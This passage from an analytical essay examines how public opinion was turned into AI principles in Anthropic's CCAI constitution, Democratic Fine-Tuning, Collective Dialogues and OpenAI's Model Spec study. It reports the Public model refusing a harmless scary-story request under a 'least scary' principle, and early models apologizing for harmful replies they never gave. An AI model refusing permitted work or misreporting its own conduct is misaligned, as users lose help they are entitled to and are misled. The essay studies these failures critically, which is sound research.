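Huang and colleagues had no obvious cutoff for how much agreement a statement needed, so they matched the length of Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas across 58 principles. Two people independently broke the public's statements down into ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The team then took statements from the top of the GAC ranking until it had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

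The team gave the two documents a similar length and density of ideas because it hadn't modified its training algorithms for the new constitution, and thought the algorithms were more likely to work if the documents matched. Matching them also made the two models easier to compare.

Matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution makes sense for an experiment, but it means that the length of a company document determined how much agreement a statement needed to be included. If that document had contained 60 ideas, some statements that passed would have failed, while 150 ideas would have let in statements with less support. The count also depends on judgment, because the seed statement about freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination could be one idea or four. Counting it as four would leave less room for other statements.

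Huang and colleagues mention three alternatives. They could have chosen another threshold, or matched the number of principles instead of the number of ideas. They could also have kept every statement and used higher-scoring ones more often in training. That would have avoided a sharp cutoff, where a statement at 0.72 has no influence and one at 0.73 has as much as any other.

The published Public constitution lists its principles without scores. The highest-scoring statement reached 0.96, but readers can't tell from the list which principles were nearly unanimous and which barely qualified.

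### How much depended on chance

Many statements scored close to the cutoff. The median GAC was 0.70, only 0.023 below it, so small errors could change which statements were included.

CCAI collected an average of at most 139 votes per retained statement, or about 70 from each of the two groups if they were the same size. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, each group's agreement rate would have a standard error of about 0.043 (√(0.85 × 0.15 / 70)). Multiplying the two rates gives a GAC of about 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.05. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would have about a one in three chance of passing by luck.

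Groups of unequal size would increase the error, to about 0.06 with an 80–20 split, because the smaller group would cast few votes. Polis also shows some statements more often than others, so the votes were spread unevenly. A statement with only 50 votes would have an error of nearly 0.09. Under the standard formula, a statement scores 0.73 if just five people in each group vote on it and all of them agree.

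These figures are calculated as if the groups were known, but the software estimated the groups from the same incomplete votes. To test the effect of missing votes, Blair and colleagues used two sets of approval votes that researchers collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters could approve of more than one candidate, unlike on the official ballot. The team hid some of the votes and recalculated the ranking. GAC rankings became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes were visible. When the team imitated Polis's way of choosing what to show people and few votes were visible, the rankings tended to run opposite to the true ones.

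CCAI's rate of 14% is far below half, but the comparison probably makes it look worse than it was. The French datasets covered only 16 and 12 candidates, so at that rate each voter would have judged about two of them. CCAI's participants voted on an average of 38 statements each, which gives the software much more data on each person. The data are public, so a researcher could hide a random half of the votes, form the groups again and count how many of the same statements pass.

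The French data also show how much the grouping can matter. In the 2007 dataset, 47% of voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but GAC ranked him 11th out of 12 because of how the software had divided the voters. Two measures proposed by Blair and colleagues ranked him first. They treat each candidate as dividing the voters into those who approve and those who don't, score every other candidate across that divide, and average the results, so they don't rely on one set of groups. The two measures' rankings also changed much less than GAC's when votes were missing. An operator could apply the same approach to statements on Polis.

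### What the rule removes

GAC removes contested trade-offs almost automatically. For example, CCAI had two seed statements on the common good and individual liberty. If 80% of one group put the common good first and 20% put liberty first, and the other group split the opposite way, each statement would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Even if 65% of each group put the common good first, that statement would score only 0.42. One side of a trade-off can pass only if few people in either group take the other side.

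The constitution still contains conflicts, because participants voted on each statement separately and could approve two that contradict each other. One principle in the Public constitution favors responses that go along with the conversation "without filter", and another favors courtesy in every situation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

The rule also discards agreement about what an AI *shouldn't* do, unless someone words it as a prohibition. If 90% of both groups reject a statement, its GAC is only 0.01, even though the groups agree with each other. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes a formula that would give it 0.82 by adding the product of the two groups' rejection rates to the product of their agreement rates. CCAI participants voted down "AI should have emotion". If both groups rejected it, the operators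 could have turned that result into a principle against claiming to have emotions, like the one in Anthropic's own constitution.

A low score can therefore mean several things. A statement scores 0.25 if half of each group agrees with it, and about the same if 96% of one group and 26% of the other agree. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues list a few statements with low overall agreement separately from those that divided the groups. One of the low-agreement statements was that AI shouldn't be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

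Their measure of polarization doesn't detect divisions between groups either. It equals 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agree and disagree, and its median across the statements was 0.25, which they describe as low. A statement with 90% agreement and 10% disagreement scores only 0.2. The first statement in the earlier table would get that score if nobody voted "pass", yet it failed because support was lower in the smaller group.

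In its four Polis datasets, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it appealed to both groups. This is some evidence that such a rule doesn't favor vague statements, which different groups can read in different ways, though four datasets can't rule out that it does. The Public constitution does contain some vague statements, including one that favors the most "acceptable" response.

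### Keeping disagreements in proportion

An operator that wants to preserve disagreements can select statements as a set instead of judging each one separately. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), 100 participants wrote their opinions, and the system condensed these opinions into five statements. A language model wrote statements to suit particular groups of participants and predicted how much each participant would like any new statement. A voting rule then chose a set in which each viewpoint's share matched its support.

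The basic requirement is called justified representation. When five statements are chosen to represent 100 people, any group of 20 who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of a statement in the final set. This guarantee is weak, because two very popular statements might satisfy it and leave the choice of the other three unrestricted. The researchers therefore introduced a balanced version, which also assigns 20 people to each of the five statements.

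If 60 people put the common good first and 40 put liberty first, the balanced set might contain three statements for the first view and two for the second. GAC would probably reject all five. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, also accounts for the length of statements and warns that giving two opposing opinions equal space can be "highly misleading" if one is much more common.

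In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several selection rules on data from Remesh. No rule was best on every criterion. Their own rule, which adds a variety requirement to balanced representation, gave the best compromise between proportional representation and variety for sets of up to five statements. They warn that consensus-seeking rules can erase minority views.

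A proportional set works well as a report to a parliament or a company, but it is harder to use as a constitution. A grader model that follows a principle favoring liberty in some comparisons and an opposing principle in others may produce contradictory training data. Someone would first have to decide when each principle applies.

### Counting strength of feeling

CCAI weighted every vote and every admitted statement equally, though Huang and colleagues recognize that some principles probably matter more to people than others. Inclusive.AI, the OpenAI grant team that worked with people with disabilities, let participants show how strongly they felt by distributing tokens among statements.

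Suppose ten people have ten tokens each and must choose between two rules for a chatbot that describes images. Eight people slightly prefer short descriptions and spend two tokens each on that rule. The other two are blind, and each spends all ten tokens on a rule requiring full descriptions. Short descriptions would win an ordinary vote 8–2, but full descriptions win 20–16 when tokens are counted.

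A fixed budget discourages exaggeration, because anyone who spends ten tokens on one rule has none left for the others. This partly answers DeepMind's objection to comparing people's strength of feeling. But tokens can also help an organized group that cares about a single issue, since its members lose little by spending everything on it. Quadratic voting, a common variation, limits this by requiring more tokens for each extra vote for the same statement, so that one vote takes one token, two take four and three take nine. With ten tokens, each blind participant could then cast three votes for full descriptions. The other eight could cast one vote each with the tokens they spent before, and short descriptions would win 8–6.

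## Turning public statements into principles

CCAI's participants voted on sentences such as "The AI should be fair". Constitutional AI trains a model using instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers had to convert the winning statements into that form. Participants did not vote on the converted versions.

### Four editors from two organizations

The paper's list of contributions credits this stage to Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project and Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. Anthropic had stayed out of individual moderation decisions, but its staff helped edit the winning statements.

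Huang and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Two people split the statements into distinct ideas, but only to count them for the cutoff.
2. Three people independently looked for statements that repeated or resembled each other, merged them, and settled their differences by consensus.
3. The team reworded each result as an instruction, usually beginning "Choose the response that...", and tried to change as little else as possible.

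Having the editors work independently first is a good safeguard because it reveals differences they might miss if they edited together. But the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed, which would show how much the outcome depended on them. It also describes no independent check on the rewording.

The published principles were edited with some restraint. One favors the response "least likely to be unbecoming or cheating behavior or habits", an ungrammatical phrase that a heavier edit would have fixed.

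### Why the team merged statements

In their blog post, Huang and colleagues give a social reason and a technical one for not repeating ideas in the constitution. Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so several participants may unknowingly submit the same idea. An idea that appeared five times in the constitution could accidentally have five times the influence of one that appeared once.

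The technical reason was the same as for the cutoff. The team wanted to stay close to Anthropic's 58 principles, which are longer and denser than the public's statements.

This justifies joining short statements, but it is a weaker reason for removing repetition, because Anthropic's own constitution is repetitive. The word "harmless" appears in it six times, and four principles in a row concern what might offend people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the repetition, but thought that removing duplicates from the public's list was more principled than arbitrarily giving some ideas extra weight. The two constitutions therefore differ in editing style as well as content, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the two models to the public's opinions alone.

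The team also considered leaving the duplicates in, which it thought might have preserved majority opinion better. This is doubtful, because the number of versions of an idea on the list depended on how many copies the moderators had already rejected as well as how many people had written it. Weighting statements by their scores, which the team also considered, would have been a sounder way to reflect what most people wanted, because votes are a better guide to support.

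### How merging changed the weights

A table in the paper's appendix shows how 72 statements were merged into 34 of the 75 principles. If the table is complete, the other 41 principles came from one statement each, and the team started with 113 statements. The shares below show how much of the list each subject takes up before and after merging, which matters if training draws every principle equally often.

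| Subject | Statements before | Principles after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and honesty | 13 | 8 | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Objectivity | 10 | 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Racism and sexism | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Any statement left unmerged | 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Merging turned ten statements on objectivity into four principles: be unbiased, give all sides, prefer facts to opinion, and encourage users to check other sources. Their combined share of the list fell by about 40%, while the share of every unmerged statement rose by half. The principle against "jealousy towards humans" now has the same weight as the one against racism and sexism.

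The editors left in some near-duplicates, so merging reduced the influence of repetition but did not remove it. Two principles oppose misinformation, two are about boundaries, and at least ten concern honesty or accuracy.

Merging statements also produced sentences that nobody had voted on. For example, CCAI combined three statements into one principle favoring the response that most encourages the common good, inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities flourish. Suppose 85% of participants agreed with each of the three. If the same people objected every time, 85% would accept the combination. If different people objected to each statement, only 55% would accept all three. Most of CCAI's mergers join statements with nearly the same meaning, so the true figure for them is probably near the top of that range.

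The editing removed some details. "AI should only be used as a tool for good" is partly a demand on the people who use AI, but the editors merged it into a principle about responses that are oriented towards the good, which places no demands on users or companies. They also treated "The AI should be fair" as part of a statement that it must be "fair and impartial". A participant who thinks fairness sometimes means giving extra help to people who need it might not agree with the combined statement.

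One merger can't be checked from the paper. The constitution includes a principle favoring responses that accept, and encourage acceptance of, people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. According to the table, this principle combines three statements, but in their place it prints two statements about asking users for clarification, which also appear in the next row, where they belong. This looks like a copying error. Readers therefore can't tell whether participants named all five characteristics or the editors added some of them, or whether participants asked the AI to encourage acceptance as well as to be accepting itself.

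### When a ban becomes a comparison

The team had asked participants for statements in the form "The AI should..." because people found that clearer. Constitutional AI needs to compare two responses, so some rewording was unavoidable. Often it did little harm, as when "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but other statements changed more.

| Statement | Principle, without its opening words | What changed |
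|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never sexually harass users" | "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | A ban on an act became a comparison of how users might see it |
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately" | "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" | "Always" and "immediately" are gone |
| "...balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum" | "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation" | A rule about politics became a rule about everything |

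A comparison works like a ban when one response breaks the rule and the other doesn't. If both break it, the grader model must still choose one, and training then favors the milder violation. If neither breaks it, the grader must choose based on some smaller difference. For example, a response that mentions being an AI might beat an equally honest one that doesn't, even though no participant asked for a reminder in every reply.

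Turning a statement into a comparison between responses also changes how much of a quality is enough. Someone who says that an AI should be creative may be satisfied once it can write a decent poem. The principle "Choose the response that is most creative" has no such limit, and it also applies to questions about tax.

The editors could keep a prohibition. Two principles, on self-harm and illegal acts, also specify which responses the grader must *not* choose, as Anthropic's constitution does. Other phrases in the public constitution also seem to come from Anthropic's. The words "least likely to be viewed as" appear in Anthropic's four principles about non-Western and less industrialized societies, which may explain how a ban on harassing users became a principle about what users would regard as harassment.

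The rewording could also affect how the two constitutions compare. Huang and colleagues observe that the public's principles more often promote good behavior than discourage bad behavior. But the prohibition "Ai should not lie" seems to have become an encouragement to be "as truthful as possible". A few such changes wouldn't account for the whole difference, since well over half of the public's principles are positive.

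### "Choose the response that is least scary"

The best-known example of what can go wrong is the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked the two trained models for a very scary story about death, the Standard model began a story about a girl at home alone who hears a noise downstairs. The Public model declined on the grounds that it wasn't "comfortable providing scary stories involving graphic depictions of death or violence", although the request hadn't mentioned anything graphic.

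Huang and colleagues link the refusal to this principle, which Anthropic's constitution doesn't contain. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak. Two of them wrote test prompts to bring out differences between the models, and the paper prints one answer from each. The Public constitution also has principles against condoning violence and in favor of good mental health, either of which could have contributed.

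The paper doesn't include the statement behind the principle, although it should be in the data the team released. The principle isn't in the merging table, so it probably came from a single statement such as "The AI should not be scary". A participant who agreed with that could have meant that a chatbot shouldn't menace people or behave like a killer robot in a film, without objecting to ghost stories. The rewording moved the requirement from the AI's character to the text of each response, and a ghost story is a scary text even if the AI that writes it is friendly.

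In the blog post, Huang and colleagues describe an alternative that would have kept the public's wording. Every principle would have read "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X", with the original statement in place of X. They saw that this would avoid too much editorializing, but rejected it because it departed from the style of the constitution they knew worked.

The template would still have forced a comparison, and the grader might still have rejected the scary story. But it would have given the grader a sentence about how an AI should behave, which leaves room for a story the user requested. It would also have let anyone trace a principle to its source.

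A researcher could test how much the rewording matters without training a new model by having the grader judge the same pairs of responses twice, once with the reworded principle in the template and once with the original statement. If the grader's choices rarely changed, the rewording had little effect. The prompts should include ordinary requests, such as for ghost stories, because a rule can look harmless when all the test questions are about obvious abuse.

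### What the public's list contains

The Public constitution and Anthropic's share about half their concepts. Huang and colleagues estimated this by independently labeling each principle with a word or two, such as "objectivity", then looking for matches and agreeing on the difficult cases. One match, between the public's principle about sexual harassment and Anthropic's preference for responses that are least "negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful", was borderline, so a stricter reader might have found less overlap.

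Both documents include principles favoring respect for privacy, equal treatment and responses that contribute to the good of humanity. The public's document puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. It favors responses that are clear, concise and adaptable to people with disabilities. It also has principles favoring creativity and responses that work as an educational tool.

Anthropic's list covers several subjects that the public's doesn't. It favors responses that are suitable for children and that don't give the impression of medical, legal or financial expertise. Most of its last 15 principles concern an AI's threat to humanity, desire for power or interest in its own survival, while only a handful of the public's 75 do. Participants may have worried less about these risks than Anthropic's staff did, or they may have thought one clear rule against threatening humanity was enough.

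The 50% figure is about which ideas appear, so it doesn't measure emphasis. An idea that one document mentions once and the other repeats six times still counts as shared. Two constitutions could overlap completely by this measure and still lead a model to behave differently.

When Anthropic published the public's list of principles, it printed those shared with its own constitution in bold and included that constitution for comparison. Readers can therefore recount the shared principles, but they can't tell from the list which principles the editors merged.

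### Letting a chatbot find the value behind an opinion

Some teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 interpreted people's opinions differently. In the project Democratic Fine-Tuning, a chatbot rewrote participants' opinions while they were still present and could object.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial with 500 people, recruited to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered a difficult question that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. The process took 15 to 20 minutes:

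1. The participant told the chatbot how ChatGPT should respond.
2. The chatbot asked follow-up questions, including about personal stories and role models, to find out what mattered to the participant.
3. It wrote a "values card" summarizing this, which the participant could edit until satisfied.
4. The participant read three stories, written by a language model, about people who had moved from one value to another. For each, they judged whether the person had become wiser.

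One story was about a parent who shifted focus from discipline to encouraging a child's curiosity. If most participants thought such a change was wise, and few disagreed, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. Of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider, the team dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

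The chatbot was designed to find the values behind what the team calls "ideological commitments". If a participant said that the girl should talk to a local religious leader, the value might be that she should have wise mentors. "Her body, her choice" might become a value about people having to live with their own decisions. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans and Democrats agreed much more about these values than about abortion.

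This is an unusually direct way of checking an interpretation, and participants seem to have liked it. In a survey afterwards, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. The team also reports that participants endorsed their cards more strongly than their own earlier answers.

Still, a person who says "Every life is precious" may mean exactly that. The designers assumed that something more widely shared lies beneath such a statement, and a polite participant might accept a well-written card that misses what they meant. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a card that the chatbot wrote for someone else. If many of them accepted it as their own, approval of the cards would be weak evidence that the chatbot had understood the participants.

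The stories may also have made agreement more likely. The parent in the example comes to *realize* that curiosity covers everything they need, so the story suggests an answer. Giving half the participants an equally sympathetic story with the opposite conclusion would show how much this affected agreement.

The question was also easier to agree on than the one a chatbot has to answer. The team asked what ChatGPT should take into account, and accepts that people will always disagree about exactly how it should respond. Two people might both want the girl to explore her confusion but disagree about whether the chatbot should mention a clinic.

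Participants approved a card or a change in values, not a model's behavior. The team warns that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had real consequences. Its later paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them* (2024), argues that the text or data used to align a model should meet six criteria, including being detailed, legitimate and auditable. It proposes the moral graph as an example but leaves the training to future work.

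### Drafts by a model, choices by experts and a final vote

In Collective Dialogues, Konya and colleagues aimed to produce finished policies. Participants voted on each other's answers, then a language model generated possible policy clauses, experts curated them, and members of the public voted on the result.

In its summary of the grant program, OpenAI reports that every policy guideline from the sessions with US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. This included the guidelines on vaccine information, a divisive subject in the United States.

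The 72% support is less than CCAI required. A statement with exactly 72% support in both of CCAI's opinion groups would have scored 0.52, far below its cutoff of 0.723. But CCAI scored statements before anyone edited them, while the 72% is for the final policy guidelines that the process produced. The 72% is therefore better evidence of whether people accept the final wording.

The vote doesn't show what the experts left out. If they removed a popular clause they considered unwise, participants could approve the remaining policy without knowing the clause had existed. A list of rejected clauses, with reasons, would solve this and take little work to compile.

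Some participants could not accept the result despite its high support. Every session included a small group who felt strongly that restricting what AI assistants may answer was wrong. Majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with, and rewording would not have satisfied them because they objected to any restriction.

OpenAI also notes that some participants in the program were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process used AI. In the Collective Dialogues trials, people still saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate when humans made some of the decisions, such as curating the clauses or voting on the policy. A clause calling for regular updates to the policy as new issues arise and AI changes was popular with different groups of participants, with 85% support on average.

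### Cases instead of principles

The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that a short list of general rules can't provide enough detail for the situations a model will face, and points out that the law relies on precedents as well as constitutions. According to the project repository that OpenAI (2023) published, another grant team, Case Law for AI Policy, aimed to collect scenarios that people could use as precedents when deciding how an AI should act in similar ones. Experts, laypeople and others with a stake in the outcome would all contribute.

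The team held workshops with experts and recorded their opinions as "dimensions" and considerations that applied to particular scenarios. As an invented example, suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether they can stop paying rent because the heating has broken. A lawyer might say that a good answer depends on where the tenant lives, whether the landlord knows about the problem and how likely eviction is. Each of these would be a dimension, and changing one would create a new case.

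A collection of cases avoids some of the problems with "least scary" because it could include both a child who wants a bedtime story and an adult who wants a horror story, with a different judgment for each. Huang and colleagues recommend work in which participants would judge a model's behavior in specific cases.

But precedents need interpretation too. Someone has to decide which earlier case a new question resembles, and the tenant's question could look like a request for legal information or for help breaking a contract. A grader model would probably make that decision many thousands of times during training, without human review of each one. Experts are also a poor substitute for the public on questions of value. A lawyer knows the risks of withholding rent, but has no special authority on whether a chatbot should respect a tenant's decision to take them.

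### Asking people whether the wording is right

The projects gave the job of interpretation to different people or programs, and only some of them went back to participants.

| Project | Who interpreted people's opinions | Did participants approve the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| CCAI | Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No, they voted on the statements before merging and rewording |
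| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot | Each participant approved their own card |
| Collective Dialogues | A language model, then experts | Yes, in a vote on the policy |
| Case Law | Experts and the research team | OpenAI's summary mentions no public vote |

With modest extra effort, CCAI could have added a vote on whether each principle meant the same thing as the statements it came from. Voters would have seen the principle next to those statements. If 400 people had each checked about half of the 75 principles, the team would have collected some 15,000 answers, or about 200 per principle. That is less than half the number of votes it had already gathered.

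Many people would probably have accepted "least scary" as a fair rewording of a statement that an AI shouldn't be scary, because the wording is so similar. The problem appears only when the grader applies the principle to something like a request for a ghost story. The vote would therefore work better if people also saw two responses to a real request and which one the grader had chosen under the principle. Someone who had agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary could then see that the grader had rejected the scarier story, and say that this wasn't what they meant.

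## What the developer does with the result

A list of principles has no effect until a developer trains a model on it or adds it to the company's own rules. Anthropic trained a model on the Public constitution, and OpenAI added some of the proposals from its 2025 study to its own rules.

### Training on the public's principles

To save time and computing power, Huang and colleagues trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller version of Claude. They used the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, number of training steps and random seeds for both models, so they could attribute differences in behavior to the constitutions.

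The two models also shared a set of harmful prompts. The grader model compares two responses to each prompt, so a principle can influence training only if the responses to some prompts differ in how well they follow it. If a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, for example, two refusals may be equally accessible to people with disabilities, so a principle about accessibility would give the grader little basis for choosing between them. In their blog post, Huang and colleagues call the shared prompts "likely a mistake" that they noticed too late to fix.

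Training the two models on different prompts would have made it impossible to tell whether the prompts or the principles made them differ. Training four models would have avoided this problem. For each constitution, one model would have used the original prompts and the other would have used prompts suited to the public's principles. If the new prompts had changed the Public model much more than the Standard one, that would have shown that the original prompts limited the effect of the public's principles.

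The first versions of both models were annoying, as the team put it. One answered the prompt "hey" by apologizing for "inappropriate and harmful" responses it had supposedly given earlier. The cause was in the reward model, which learned from human raters' judgments of helpfulness and from the grader's judgments of harmlessness under the constitution. There was so much harmlessness data that the reward model favored harmless responses far more than helpful ones. The team reduced the weight of this data, using human evaluations as a guide. In simplified form, training minimizes this sum:

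total error = error on helpfulness data + w × error on harmlessness data

Lowering w, the weight on the harmlessness data, makes the model less apologetic. It also reduces the influence of all 75 principles, because the constitution affects only that data. The choice of w may therefore matter more than many of the editing decisions. Huang and colleagues don't report its value, and they describe the adjustment in the blog post but not in the main text of the paper. They applied it to both models, so it didn't favor either, but it may have made them more alike.

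The team also left the model to settle conflicts between principles during training. The grader applies one principle at a time, and the reward model learns some mixture of the grader's choices. Huang and colleagues write that such trade-offs will need "much more human input and care" in practice.

The team also doubts that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who developed Constitutional AI. An outside group with its own public constitution would probably have needed a developer's cooperation too.

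### What the tests found

The table shows four of the results. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The team set the released Claude Instant 1.2 at zero as a reference point.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
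| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles didn't make the model less capable, which is what one would expect from rules that have little to do with mathematics.

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias that includes questions with too little information to answer. For instance, a text might mention a deaf student and a hearing student, then ask which of them failed the exam. An unbiased model answers that this can't be determined from the text. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, and lower scores than Claude Instant on six. The gap between the Public and Standard models was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result.

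That is plausible, but a more general habit of declining to guess would also lower a model's bias score. The team trained only one final model on each constitution, so the nine results aren't independent confirmations. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much BBQ scores vary by chance. The blog post calls the difference "clear but small", whereas the paper's abstract presents it as one of the method's main benefits.

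Another test, OpinionQA, compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every group's, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often refused to give an opinion. This result is compatible with the model's training on principles from the US public, since people may want a chatbot to stay out of arguments that they have themselves.

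For the Elo ratings, paid raters chatted with two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The blog post reports no significant differences in helpfulness or harmlessness, but the paper describes the 22-point gap in harmlessness as "only just statistically significant". With a gap of that size, raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. With this many comparisons, the gap has a standard error of roughly 13 points. That puts it about 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so either description is understandable.

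It is less clear which model did better. The researchers label these scores "harmfulness" in their table, which would mean the Standard model did worse. In the text, they call them harmlessness scores but conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*, where they probably meant "harmless".

In a December 2023 memo to policymakers, Huang and colleagues wrote that people found the two models "equally helpful and harmless". That claim is too strong, because the harmlessness results are consistent with both no gap and a gap of about 47 points, at which raters would prefer one model 57% of the time.

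The team acknowledges that none of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. The closest evidence comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, and the Standard model refused to answer. When they quoted a public principle about giving information only with high confidence, the Public model agreed with it, while the Standard model denied having principles "in that sense". But a model that agrees with a quoted principle may still ignore it in other conversations.

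A direct test would need perhaps 20 ordinary requests for each of the 75 principles, all of them requests where that principle matters. Raters would see two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one that fit the principle better. The Public model should win clearly on principles found only in its constitution, and about half the time on principles found in both constitutions. This would take 1,500 comparisons, the same total as 500 for each of the three pairs of models.

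### How OpenAI compared the public with its rules

The participants in OpenAI's 2025 study originally came from more than 50 countries. They could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement biased the sample.

Participants saw synthetic user prompts, not the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project that used the same data, lists the parts of the Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. The study was much less likely to reveal disagreement about other parts, such as whether OpenAI's or a user's instructions take priority when they conflict.

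For each prompt, OpenAI generated three responses to represent different realistic opinions and a fourth with GPT-4o, an earlier model. Participants who wanted another kind of response could only describe it. Participants also rated six criteria for a good response, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Nobody else saw the criteria they added, so participants couldn't support each other's ideas the way they could on Polis.

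OpenAI then built a "Model Spec Ranker" to rank the same responses by its own rules. The ranker is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) instructed to apply the Spec. The version based on GPT-5 Thinking agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

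The 80% agreement rate can hide important disagreements. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Four responses make six pairs, so a participant who ranked them A, B, C, D would agree with a ranking of B, A, C, D on five of the six, or 83%. Yet the two rankings differ on which response is best, which matters because a user normally sees only one response.

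The figure also depends on how the ranker interprets the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply differently. The ranker had also been trained on human preferences, so its rankings might match participants' even where the Spec gives little guidance. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, OpenAI could learn little about the document from the figure.

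### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated one, a reasoning model analyzed participants' rankings and explanations and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied each proposed version, and the system selected changes that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI tested this with large batches of conversations and with one conversation at a time, and the two sets of proposals overlapped substantially.

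The weakness of this method is that it uses the same ranker to find the problem and evaluate the solution. A new sentence might raise agreement because of how this model interprets it, without making the rule clearer to people or other models. OpenAI accepts that another base model could give different results. Testing the proposals with a second ranker, ideally from another company, would catch some of these cases.

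In the other version, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

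OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer what a user intends. The research team revised the proposals during the review, so the final wording depended on both what someone inferred from the rankings and what reviewers would accept.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

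OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting company's summary of the study, reproduces one of the adopted changes and describes two areas where OpenAI didn't follow participants' preferences. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions.

| What the proposal would allow | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate | Adopted | It clarifies the existing rule |
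| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safe deployment needs more research and product work |

The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". A reader could take "general" to exclude a speech for a particular candidate. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign. It still bans exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate people.

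The change resolved an ambiguity without giving participants the tailored content many of them wanted. On erotica, OpenAI said participants' preferences matched what it already intended to allow, so the dispute was about timing and safeguards. In these three decisions, OpenAI adopted the proposal that required the least change to its policy, though three are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. According to its *Model Spec* (2025), published two months after the study, users and developers can't override "root" rules but can override a "guideline" through context alone. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Public input therefore has the least influence on the rules that users can't change for themselves. OpenAI justifies root rules by saying that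 many of them guard against catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts, so a mistake would be more serious.

Other documents can also limit what an adopted change achieves. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits using its products to create campaign emails, texts or social media posts at scale, so a campaign that mass-produces messages for a broad audience would break the rules even though a model may be willing to write one. Participants had no vote on these rules. A change to the Spec may also not fully take effect, because the Spec describes intended behavior and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

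OpenAI didn't ask participants to approve the final proposals. It recognizes that the only way to be sure of their views would be to ask them about each change and its effects on the model. Asking them was feasible, because 685 of the original participants later returned for Hitzig and colleagues' study, where they ranked new responses but didn't vote on the Spec.

### What happened to public input afterwards

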